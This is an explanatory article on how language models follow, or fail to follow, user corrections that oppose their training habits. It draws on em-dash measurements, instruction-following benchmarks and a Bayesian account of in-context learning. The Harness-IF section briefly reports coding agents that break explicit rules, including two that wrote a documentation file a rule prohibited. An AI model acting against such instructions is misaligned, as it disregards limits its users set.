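# How language models adapt to corrections that go against their training

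## What happens when a user corrects a model

Language models pick up writing habits during training. When a user objects to one of these habits, the model has to write differently for the rest of the conversation, even though the correction doesn't retrain it. In the best-known case, ChatGPT used the em dash so often that readers came to treat it as a sign of machine-written text. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, the chatbot kept using the dash after users told it to stop.

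In November 2025, after the release of a new model, GPT-5.1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a "small-but-happy win": if a user banned em dashes in ChatGPT's custom instructions, "it finally does what it's supposed to do". Custom instructions are standing requests that a user writes in the settings and that apply to every chat. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, conceded in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that the feature had not always worked before. Some users had banned the dash and still got it, and others had set a personality that drifted as the conversation went on.

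The success was only partial. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed to users who replied to Altman with new em dashes from their own chats, whether or not they had told ChatGPT to avoid them. OpenAI had also made ChatGPT write a public apology for ruining the em dash, and the apology contained one. The company had not changed the model's *default* behavior, so ChatGPT still used em dashes when users gave no instruction about them.

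In *The Last Fingerprint*, the independent researcher E. M. Freeburg (2026) measured the habit by asking models for essays under three conditions: no rule about style, a ban on markdown (the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type), and a ban on both markdown and em dashes.

| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
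| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Em dashes banned too | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The samples are small, but the models differed widely. When told to use no dashes, GPT-4.1 used two thirds fewer, which was still more than the average of 3.23 that Freeburg counted in eight published essays by human writers. Claude Opus 4.6 had used dashes at a similar rate before the instruction and used none after it.

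Newer models have mostly stopped overusing em dashes by default. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the marketing agency Graphite found 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words in text from Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 2.92 for its predecessor, when neither model was given instructions about dashes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also used em dashes far less often than human writers do. But users still have many other habits to object to. Graphite found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 uses at least twice as often as human writers do.

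### What a correction has to work against

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again. Most keyboards have no key for the em dash, so human writers often have to go out of their way to type one. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out that for a model, the em dash is simply another token.

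Two things settle the probabilities:

p(next token | context; weights)

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed once the model is in use. The *context* is all the text the model reads when it produces the next token: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the earlier turns of the conversation, files, and the results of any tools. A user cannot change the weights, so a correction can affect the model within a session only if it is in the context. The same is true of custom instructions, whose effect OpenAI's help pages compare to that of a system message. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), changes to custom instructions applied only to new conversations until GPT-5.1. A user who banned dashes in the settings halfway through a chat could therefore see no effect in that chat, even if the model followed its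 instructions perfectly.

A correction works against the *training prior*, the probability a model gives to an output because of its training, before anything in the conversation makes that output more or less likely. Both main stages of training give the model defaults. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and picks up the habits of that text. In post-training, developers use example conversations and ratings of the model's answers to turn it into an assistant, which strengthens some habits and weakens others.

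Freeburg compared one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, before and after post-training. The pretrained version produced 4 em dashes in 8,186 words and the post-trained version produced none, while markdown features fell from 28 to 5. Four dashes are too few to show much about how post-training affects their use. The comparison between companies is stronger evidence. Their models all learned from large amounts of web text, but ranged from zero to more than ten dashes per 1,000 words, and differences in post-training are a likely reason. Freeburg also suggests that the dash is a remnant of markdown, but its origin is unsettled. Other guesses include that the models were trained on a great deal of nineteenth-century prose.

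A model told never to use dashes has to overcome its prior at every place where a dash could go, so the ban is hard to follow completely. Under the ban, GPT-4.1 averages about two dashes per 500 words. If dashes occurred independently of one another, only about one 500-word reply in seven would contain none (e^−1.93 ≈ 0.15). A user who sees a dash in six replies out of seven will say that the model ignores the instruction, even though the instruction has removed most of the dashes.

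Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, in which a correction can affect later words only through *attention heads*, the only components that move information between positions in the text. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each token enters it as a vector, a long list of numbers. In every layer, each head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and copies information from there to the current one. *Feed-forward layers* then transform the information at each position separately. The heads and feed-forward layers add their results to the same running vector, the *residual stream*. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a research group that studies the inner workings of models, trace this idea to a post by Anthropic. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token, and the scores into probabilities. GPT-3, OpenAI's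 large model of 2020, had 96 layers with 96 heads in each, and a running vector of 12,288 numbers.

Researchers use the term *in-context learning* for a change in behaviour that comes from the context while the weights stay the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, made the term popular. Its experiments typically gave the model between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task, followed by a new case to complete. Its definition also allowed an instruction in place of examples, but most later research on the mechanism studied only examples. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argued for extending the term to every case where earlier text helps to predict later text in a non-trivial way. These cases include working out what a pronoun refers to and using instructions, role prompts and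 explanations. By 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind were also applying the term to feedback in conversation.

A model that follows a user's correction may not be learning anything new. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a task from the prompt or recognised one it had seen in training. Recognition seems the better description for most corrections of style. A model that writes American dates was also trained on a great many European ones, so a correction only has to get it to use that format. Recognition seems a poorer description when the user has just invented a naming scheme, because that scheme was not in the training data.

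### From the correction to the tenth reply

Suppose a user asks for a travel itinerary and the model writes "March 4, 2026". The user replies, "Write dates as day-month-year."

The user's correction enters the context as a handful of tokens. It has little effect on the model's next reply until the text reaches a date, for example after the words "You arrive on". Without the correction, the name of a month would be by far the most likely next token. With it, attention heads at that position can draw on the words "day-month-year" in the correction, and what they add to the residual stream raises the probability of "4" and lowers that of "March". If the shift is large enough, the reply reads "4 March 2026". The same process repeats at the next date.

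Ten turns after the correction, the model's weights are unchanged, and it does not store the rule anywhere outside the context. Its attention heads still have to pick out the same few tokens, which may now be thousands of tokens back. The first itinerary, with its "March 4", is also still in the context, and the user may have pasted in a booking confirmation with American dates. Each of the model's own replies since the correction makes it more likely to follow the rule if that reply followed it, and less likely if it didn't.

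A model shows *uptake* if it follows the correction in its next reply, and *persistence* if it still follows it in later replies. It shows *reversion* if it follows the correction at first and then returns to its trained default. If the itinerary goes back to "March 9" on the tenth turn, the model has reverted.

A model's promise to follow a correction is easy to mistake for actually following it. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) show two leading models responding to a user who writes "be concise" after a lengthy explanation. One model rewrites the explanation in a few sentences. The other says it will keep its responses concise but leaves the explanation as it was. Klissarov and colleagues count this as a failure, since the user obviously wanted a shorter explanation, but the second model's reading of the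 request as a rule for future replies is also possible, and its reply was short. The date rule similarly leaves unclear whether the model should also reissue the old itinerary. If the next reply contains no date, it gives no evidence of whether the model has adopted the rule.

A demonstration that OpenAI published with GPT-5.1 shows the older GPT-5 adopting an instruction and then reverting within four messages. The user tells GPT-5 always to respond with six words, and it agrees in exactly six. When asked where to travel in the summer, it suggests Japan in six words but then continues for several more sentences. When asked why, it answers in six words again. OpenAI picked the example to make GPT-5.1 look good (it keeps to six words throughout), and a single conversation can't show how often this happens. It does show that a model can revert and then follow the instruction again, even though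 the instruction was in the context the whole time.

*Relapse* is the opposite error, in which the model still follows an instruction that the user has withdrawn or replaced. Suppose the user decides to share the itinerary with an American colleague and asks for the month first again, but the model continues to write "4 March". *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) gives a fuller example. A user asks for a summary in bullet points, then for fewer than a hundred words, then for no bullets, and returns to the summary after a digression. The model should still keep to the word limit and leave out the bullets.

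Varshney and Yadav score each reply for persistence, the share of current rules it satisfies, and relapse, the share of withdrawn rules it still satisfies. Persistence includes the first reply, so it also measures whether the model adopts a rule to begin with. A model that uses bullets after the user has withdrawn a request for them may still be following that request, or it may use bullets by default. Varshney and Yadav therefore count relapse only for rules that the model's unconstrained answers satisfy at most 10 per cent of the time. Under this measure, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, still satisfied 11 per cent of the withdrawn rules.

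Reducing either reversion or relapse can increase the other. When Varshney and Yadav trained the same model to follow single instructions more strictly, its persistence rose from about 80 to 85 per cent on their main test, but its relapse rate also rose, from 13 to 16 per cent.

### Conventions, procedures and facts

The date format is a *convention*, a rule the user is free to set, like a spelling or a naming scheme. Neither order of day and month is truer than the other, so a model is right to adopt the correction. It is also usually easy to check whether the model has done so by looking at the dates in its output.

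Corrections of *procedure* concern how the model does a task. For example, a user may tell it to run the tests before reporting that a bug is fixed, or to ask before deleting a file. Users are normally free to set these rules too, but the finished text may look the same whether or not the model followed them, so checking requires a record of what the model did and in what order. The model may also have to apply a rule long after the user gives it, for instance if it works for an hour before it has any reason to delete a file.

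A user who corrects a model on a matter of fact can be wrong. For example, a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is asking the model to abandon correct *parametric knowledge* (what it can recall from its weights without being told in the context) for a false claim. A model that accepted this correction and kept to it for ten turns would score well on uptake and persistence, but its answer would be wrong. Evaluations of factual corrections therefore need to check whether the model should have accepted the correction, as well as whether it followed it.

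Corrections of a wrong solution are harder to follow because the model must be able to use them as well as willing to. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* that models often struggle to learn from corrective feedback in conversation. In related experiments by Klissarov and colleagues, a "teacher" model that had the solution or the test results gave hints to a "student" model without revealing the answer. Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 were tested on four sets of hard problems and still left many unsolved after several rounds of hints. A student that fails on these problems may have disregarded the hint or been unable to use it, whereas any current model can put a day before a month. The teacher's privileged information also meant that its objections were generally worth accepting, which is not guaranteed when a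 user objects.

A single correction can both set a convention and make a factual claim. Suppose a booking gives the departure as 04/03/2026, the model reads this as April 3, and the user writes, "No, that's 4 March, I put the day first." The user can decide that dates in the rest of the conversation will put the day first. But the departure date depends on how the airline writes its dates, and the user may be mistaken about that.

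## How well models follow instructions that oppose their habits

A model that obeys a rule has not necessarily adapted to it. If a user bans bullet points and the model answers in plain paragraphs, it may have followed the ban, or it may have been going to write paragraphs anyway. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how the model answers the same request when nobody mentions bullet points. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote no em dashes under Freeburg's ban, but it had hardly used any before.

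Most tests of instruction following don't record what the model would have done by default. The best known, IFEval, has 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. A model gets credit for every rule its answer satisfies, including those it would have satisfied by default. But users mostly correct things a model has just done, so nearly every correction is an *against-prior rule*, one that requires something other than the model's default. A score that mixes in easier rules will overestimate how well the model follows corrections.

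A model's ability at the underlying task can also distort the result. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), a study of small models, compares each model's answers under a standard instruction and under a non-standard one for which the usual answer is wrong. A weak model that seldom finds the usual answer will seldom repeat it either, so it can look obedient. The study therefore counts only the problems that the model got right under the standard instruction:

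failure rate = P(usual answer under the non-standard instruction | correct answer under the standard one)

This excludes problems the model can't solve. But any answer other than the usual one, even a meaningless one, counts as a success, so the rate measures how often a model falls back on the usual answer rather than how well it carries out the new instruction.

### Instructions that reverse post-training

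*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of instructions that reverse the habits a model learns in post-training. The team had worked on data for *supervised fine-tuning*, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations. In their experience, annotators write these examples to an ideal in which code has comments, advice comes in lists, and facts are correct. The benchmark has 1,012 prompts of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models score the answers, and their scores matched human-verified ones 98 per cent of the time.

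The table gives the English scores, in per cent, of OpenAI's o3 and two versions of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. The "thinking" version writes out its reasoning before answering, while the "instruct" version answers directly.

| What the model has to do | o3 | Qwen3 thinking | Qwen3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point out that a multiple-choice question has no correct option | 57 | 6 | 35 |
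| Make a set number of typos | 88 | 57 | 36 |
| Write code without comments | 83 | 80 | 85 |
| Use unusual formatting, such as ten tips with no list or paragraph breaks | 68 | 58 | 22 |
| Get a set number of easy questions wrong | 79 | 58 | 22 |
| Answer a simple question that resembles a standard exam problem | 71 | 40 | 47 |
| Follow only the last of several instructions in one prompt | 85 | 65 | 59 |
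| Answer from a text that contradicts known facts | 82 | 69 | 52 |
| All types | 76 | 54 | 40 |

The highest-scoring model was o3, with 75.7 per cent in English and 76.5 per cent in Chinese. Models that did well on ordinary instructions did not always do well on reversed ones. The instruct version of Qwen3-235B came fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on the reversed instructions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to "cognitive inertia", meaning that models struggle to depart from the idealised answers they were fine-tuned on. Some of the results fit this explanation. The instruct version of Qwen3-235B did worst on unusual formatting and deliberate mistakes, which annotators would normally reject. But it passed 85 per cent of the prompts that ban comments in code, close to the top score of 86, even though commenting code is supposed to be one of the habits. Either the model overrides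 this habit easily or the habit is weak. Zhang and colleagues didn't record what the models do without the special instructions, so their data don't show which.

Several of the reported failures have little to do with inertia. In one prompt, the user asks for one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third. Claude Opus 4 put four in the third, which took it further from correct spelling than the user wanted and looks like a counting mistake. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the weight of an empty cup, with four options between 25 and 55 grams. Claude Opus 4 calculated the correct answer, 75 grams, and noticed that it wasn't among the options, but chose 45. The prompt contained no instruction to look for errors in the question, so the model did not disobey any instruction.

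Zhang and colleagues also describe their instructions as rare in training, which is a different explanation for failure than a strong habit. A model may fail to make exactly three typos because it has had almost no practice. The most direct test of their theory would compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, as some of the swapped-label experiments in the next section do. Inverse IFEval shows that models often fail when an instruction reverses a supposed habit, but it doesn't measure how much of the failure the habit causes.

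The models can do most of what the benchmark requires. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt and kept the best, four of the five models they tested scored around 90 per cent or higher. These scores don't show that the models follow the instructions reliably, because a model that followed an instruction only one time in ten would still follow it at least once in 32 independent attempts 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^32 ≈ 0.97).

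Later models have done somewhat better. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 80.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 80.3 for Seed1.8 and 78.9 for GPT-5. Part of this rise seems to come from changes in how the test was run, because older models' scores also rose. GPT-5 went from an average of 74.9 per cent across the two languages in the original results to 78.9, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 72.5 to 75.3. In the newer results, Gemini 3 Pro scores about five points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

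### Reasoning before the answer

The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored higher than the instruct version in English (54 per cent to 40) and Chinese (71 to 43). The smaller Qwen3-30B pair showed a similar difference in English (49 to 30). Reasoning could help by letting the model restate the instruction just before it answers, plan an answer that satisfies it, and check a draft that the user never has to read.

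However, this average combines very different results for different types of instruction. In English, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B led by 36 points on unusual formatting and by 37 on deliberate mistakes. It did slightly worse on code without comments and on simple questions that resemble exam problems, and far worse at pointing out that a question has no correct option (6 per cent against 35). Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with a checkable answer, which may teach the models to choose an option even when none is correct. If so, the effect is avoidable, since o3 is also a reasoning model and scored 57 per cent on this task.

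The two versions of Qwen3 also had different post-training, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. A better test is to switch reasoning on and off in one model. Zhang and colleagues did this with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, which scored highest when it always reasoned. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) applies the same design to five sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and finds that reasoning helps with some constraints and hurts with others. But it uses the ordinary IFEval prompts, whose rules don't necessarily oppose a model's defaults.

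### Rules with and against the default

Inverse IFEval assumes that models have certain habits. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to observe them in *Harness-IF*, a study of coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands inside a program called a harness. Each of the study's 60 tasks takes several turns and comes with 25 to 35 rules, spread across the user's message, the system prompt, the project's files, and descriptions of tools and skills.

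To find the defaults, Huang and colleagues ran tasks on nine models with the rule in question left out. If at least five of the nine broke the rule when nobody had mentioned it, they labelled it against-prior. If at least five satisfied it anyway, they labelled it as aligned with the default. Their measure, *against-prior accuracy* (AP-Acc), is the share of against-prior rules that a model follows once it has been given them:

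AP-Acc = against-prior rules passed / against-prior rules tested

Huang and colleagues then tested 12 models three times on each task. Every model scored lower on the against-prior rules than on all rules together. The gap ranged from 3.6 to 7.4 points and averaged 5.81.

This understates the difference, because it compares a subset with a whole that includes it. Of the 37,616 verdicts, 19,449 concerned against-prior rules, or 51.7 per cent. If A is a model's accuracy on these rules and R its accuracy on the rest, then

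overall accuracy = 0.517 A + 0.483 R

overall accuracy − A = 0.483 (R − A)

R − A = 5.81 / 0.483 ≈ 12

Models therefore followed against-prior rules about 12 points less often than the other rules. The last column of the table shows the results of the same calculation for individual models. These results are approximate because the share of against-prior verdicts varies slightly between models.

| Accuracy (%) | All rules | Against-prior rules | Remaining rules (calculated) |
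|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8 | 75.2 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 69.8 | 81 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 78 |

Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest overall score, more than three points above Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the two score almost the same on against-prior rules, so nearly all of the lead comes from rules that don't oppose a default. Their overall ranking is therefore of little use to someone who wants a model that takes corrections well.

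The 12-point gap could arise even if models don't resist against-prior rules. Suppose a model misses one rule in five at random. It still satisfies the missed rules that match its defaults, so only the missed against-prior rules lower its score. It would score 20 points lower on against-prior rules than on aligned ones, even though it missed both equally often. AP-Acc, the share of rules against typical defaults that a model follows, is easier to interpret. It averages 72 per cent across the 12 models.

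The labels and the scoring both add uncertainty. Only 44 per cent of the against-prior verdicts rest on a label from the nine-model experiment. Most of the other labels came from earlier curation, and some have no known origin. When Huang and colleagues used only the experiment's labels, the gap rose from 5.8 to 11.8 points, which suggests that the other labels make the gap look smaller. A language model, GPT-5.2, was also involved in 87 per cent of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample of the same cases, the two models agreed on only 62 per cent of the 116 verdicts that could be compared.

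The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Among the 5,013 verdicts that a program could reach without a judge, all 12 models again did worse on against-prior rules, averaging 13.1 points below their overall score. Against-prior rules make up only a fifth of these verdicts, so the gap between them and the other rules is about 16 points, not far above the 12-point gap for the whole set.

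Models broke rules that require an action about as often as rules that forbid one (24 and 21 per cent of the time). They most often broke rules about their output, such as its language and format (29 per cent of the time). In one case, two agents wrote an extra documentation file although a rule expressly prohibited it.

Rules in the user's own message had the lowest pass rate, 54.5 per cent. All of these were against-prior rules, but their pass rate was still well below the average for such rules (AP-Acc), which was 72 per cent. This may be because the user's messages contained different rules from the other sources. In a separate experiment with pairs of conflicting rules, user messages tied for first place with system prompts and project files, so there is no sign that models generally give less weight to what the user writes.

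### Each model's own answer as the baseline

Harness-IF gives a rule the same label for every model, although models have different defaults. A ban on bullet points only requires a change from a model that would have used them. For *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore asked each model 910 questions without any formatting rules and recorded the format of its answers as a baseline. They listed 66 features, such as headings, tables and closing summaries, and wrote 5,000 instructions that each combine one of the questions with three rules. Each rule requires or forbids one feature. A rule opposes the baseline if it forbids a feature that the model's own answer had or requires one that the answer lacked.

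Most questions appear in several instructions with different combinations of rules. Gao and colleagues use this to test whether a model can make the same change consistently. Their measure is the *equal-weight multi-constraint correction rate* (EMCR). For each question, they take the rules that oppose the model's baseline and form sets of one, two and three of them. A set qualifies if its rules appear together in at least one instruction and if at least two instructions contain one or more of them. It succeeds only if the model follows every rule in the set in every instruction where that rule appears. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the shares of successful sets of each size, then

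EMCR = (R₁ + R₂ + R₃) / 3

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose unprompted answer has a bullet list and a closing invitation (such as an offer of further help) but no headings. Three rules oppose this baseline by banning bullets, requiring headings, and banning closing invitations. The rules appear in three instructions, and the model breaks only one rule, once.

| | No bullets | Add headings | No closing invitation |
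|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | followed | followed | followed |
| Instruction 2 | followed | broken | – |
| Instruction 3 | followed | – | – |

Rules that agree with the baseline fill the empty places, and the model follows all of those.

- **Sets of one:** "No bullets" succeeds and "add headings" fails. "No closing invitation" appears in only one instruction, so it doesn't qualify on its own. R₁ is 1/2.
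- **Sets of two:** All three pairs qualify, but both pairs that include headings fail. R₂ is 1/3.
- **The set of three:** It also includes headings, so R₃ is 0.

EMCR is therefore (1/2 + 1/3 + 0) / 3, or 27.8 per cent. The same model does well by other measures, since it followed five of the six opposing rules (83 per cent) and satisfied two of the three instructions completely (67 per cent). A low EMCR can result from occasional lapses as well as from ignoring instructions.

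Across ten models, EMCR ranged from 34 per cent for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B to 65 per cent for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42 per cent. Kimi K3 succeeded with 80 per cent of the single rules but only half of the sets of three. These scores are lower than they would be on randomly selected instructions, because Gao and colleagues discarded those that were easiest for models. Each model was also tested on its own set of opposing rules, so small differences between models mean little.

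For one model, Qwen3.6-27B, Gao and colleagues also measured how often it followed individual rules:

| Rules followed by Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Opposing the baseline | Agreeing with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at a time | 86.8 | 91.3 |
| Three rules together | 84.1 | 87.3 |

This model's EMCR was 48 per cent, although it followed any single opposing rule about 84 per cent of the time. The difference between opposing and agreeing rules was only three to five points, much less than the 12 points in Harness-IF. One likely reason is that the rules in ReFormBench are more specific. A rule may require three headings with particular names, which even a model that often uses headings won't produce by default. Models therefore don't follow agreeing rules automatically, which makes the comparison fairer. The measured difference may also be too small, because Gao and colleagues recorded only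 one unprompted answer per question. If a model uses bullets half the time, a single answer will often misrepresent its habit.

All ten models reasoned before they answered, but the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, still improved when Gao and colleagues told it to identify every constraint, plan a minimal structure, leave out anything the user hadn't requested, and check its answer before giving it. The share of instructions it satisfied completely rose from 53 to 65 per cent, and its EMCR rose from 40 to 46. Reasoning evidently helps a model more when the model uses it to work through the rules.

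### Tests of the newest models

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models worked as agents with simulated versions of 35 services such as Gmail and Slack. Some tasks came with extra instructions that required the agent to depart from its default behaviour, for example by checking a prerequisite before acting or using a set format for the final report.

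In 30.6 per cent of the failed attempts at these tasks, the agent achieved the right outcome but broke an instruction about how to reach it. On average, models most often broke instructions about what to say and how to present it, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow. Results varied greatly by model and type of instruction. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1 per cent of the instructions about clarification, but even the best model on procedures, GLM 5.2, broke 10 per cent of those. Models may therefore still struggle with corrections to procedure even where they have become good at following other kinds.

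These figures don't measure everyday failure rates, because the annotators started with tasks a reference model could solve and added instructions meant to make it fail. Yang and colleagues also didn't record how often each model would have satisfied the instructions without seeing them.

### When the rule comes before the mistake

In nearly all of these tests, the model receives the rule before it writes anything. Users, by contrast, usually correct a model after it makes a mistake, and the faulty reply stays in the context. ReFormBench uses the word "correction", but it also gives the rule first, and the model never sees the unprompted answer that serves as its baseline.

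Inverse IFEval comes closest to a real correction in prompts where the user changes the instructions partway through. In one, the user asks for a summary of a passage, then tells the model not to summarise it but to repeat another passage with three emojis added. Claude Opus 4 relapsed by doing both. These prompts still differ from a real correction because the instructions change within a single message, before the model has replied.

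The number of rules also matters. Users often correct one thing at a time, while ReFormBench imposes three rules at once and Harness-IF at least 25. Qwen3.6-27B followed all three ReFormBench rules in 64 per cent of its answers when they were combined. Based on its results for each rule alone, it would have done so in 70 per cent if combining them had made no difference. Its 87 per cent on individual opposing rules is probably a better guide to how it would handle a single format correction than its EMCR of 48 per cent.

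A faulty reply in the context could make the rule easier to follow, because it shows the model what the user objects to, or harder, because it gives the model an example of the old pattern to continue. None of the three benchmarks tested the same rule both when it was given in advance and when it was given after a mistake.

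## Examples as evidence against a prior

One account of in-context learning treats everything in the context as evidence about what kind of text the model is reading. A model is trained on many kinds of text, each with its own conventions, and has to infer which kind it is reading to predict the next token well. A faulty reply in the context is evidence for the old pattern, while a correction or an example in the right format is evidence for the new one. The model switches when the evidence for the new pattern outweighs its training prior. This account makes testable predictions about how many examples a switch takes and how suddenly it happens.

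### Inferring the pattern from the text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave an early mathematical version of the account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from the fact that documents follow consistent patterns. A short Wikipedia biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that has inferred this pattern can predict the rest of the page better. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden pattern a *concept*. In their example, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On this account, it does so because a concept linking names to nationalities best explains the first two lines.

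A model that fitted its training data perfectly would combine the predictions of all the concepts it had met:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The model's prediction is a sum over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. More examples shift the weight towards the concept that produced them. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the model's top answer becomes the best one available under that concept.

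The proof requires the concept to be among those in the training data. Each example must also be informative enough to outweigh the confusion caused by joining unrelated examples, since a real biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Longer examples carry more information, so they help even when the number of examples stays the same.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory by training small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the examples came from concepts not in that text. It worked in transformers and in LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads. The theory therefore describes what a model computes but doesn't specify which components compute it.

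### How the evidence adds up

When there are only two candidates, an old pattern and a new one, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

log [P(new | context) / P(old | context)] = log [P(new) / P(old)] + Σ log [P(example | new) / P(example | old)]

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the new pattern, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The first term on the right is the training prior. If the examples are independent, each one adds an amount that depends on how much more likely it is under the new pattern than under the old one.

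Suppose a model's prior favours "March 4" over "4 March" by 1,000 to 1. The user pastes in dates that put the day first, and each one favours that format by 3 to 1. After n dates, the odds of the day-first format are 3ⁿ to 1,000.

| Examples | Odds (new : old) | Log-odds (base 10) | Probability of the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1,000 | −3.0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9 : 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 81 : 1,000 | −1.1 | 7.5% |
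| 6 | 729 : 1,000 | −0.1 | 42% |
| 7 | 2,187 : 1,000 | 0.3 | 69% |
| 8 | 6,561 : 1,000 | 0.8 | 87% |
| 10 | 59,049 : 1,000 | 1.8 | 98% |

Every example raises the log-odds by the same amount, about 0.48. But the probability hardly moves during the first four examples and then rises by 79 percentage points over the next four. A user who sees only the output might think the model ignored the first few examples and then suddenly understood. The switch is even sharper if the software always picks the most likely token, because the model then writes "March 4" through the sixth example and "4 March" from the seventh on.

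An explicit instruction can have the same effect as many examples, because people rarely write "Write dates as day-month-year" and then do the opposite. If that sentence is 20,000 times more likely in a text that then puts the day first than in one that doesn't, it turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into odds of 20 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. An itinerary with twenty dates would still contain one in the old format on average.

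Real examples are seldom independent. Ten dates from one booking confirmation come from the same template, so they are weaker evidence of what the user wants than ten dates from different documents. Evidence for the old pattern also counts, so if "March 4" in the model's first reply is as informative as one of the user's dates, it cancels one of them.

### Examples with swapped labels

Researchers have tested how models weigh examples against a prior by giving them examples with the wrong labels. In an ordinary test, a model reads several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and then labels a new one. In the *flipped-label* version, every favourable review it reads is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". A model that follows the examples has to swap the usual meanings of the two words.

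Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran this test on several families of models, with 16 examples for each label. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples got a low score. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 per cent when the examples had correct labels and 22.5 per cent when all of them were flipped. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored about 10 per cent. Small models barely changed their answers. (In a summary for Google under the same title, Wei and Zhou (2023), two members of the team, attribute the fall to a different model, code-davinci-002.)

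Larger models presumably have a stronger prior about what "positive" means, which should make them less likely to follow flipped labels. Since they follow them more readily, the Bayesian account implies that they also get more evidence from each example. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the experiment with other models and again found that the larger ones followed flipped labels more readily. But size isn't sufficient, since the original GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and its accuracy fell only to chance, as it did for much smaller models.

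Lu and colleagues also replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". These examples still group the reviews in the same way, but neither word is a more natural label for a favourable review. Models nearly always did better with these labels than with flipped ones. For text-curie-001, a medium-sized model, the difference on film reviews was 74 percentage points. Only the meaning of the labels changes, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the prior.

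The same study provides the before-and-after comparison that Inverse IFEval lacked. Google's PaLM is a pretrained model, and Flan-PaLM is the same model after *instruction tuning*, a kind of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent, while no version of Flan-PaLM fell below chance. With unrelated labels, however, Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points for the smallest version. Instruction tuning made the models better at learning from examples but less likely to use familiar words in an unfamiliar way. This supports the idea that post-training can make some habits harder to override, at least in models from 2022.

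#### A partial repair

Developers can reduce this resistance with more training. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets from which they had removed the instructions. They had also replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters, so the model could work out the task only from the examples. The training data contained no flipped labels, but accuracy on flipped-label tasks rose by 26.5 points for the smallest model and 34 points for the largest. (Here a high score meant following the examples.)

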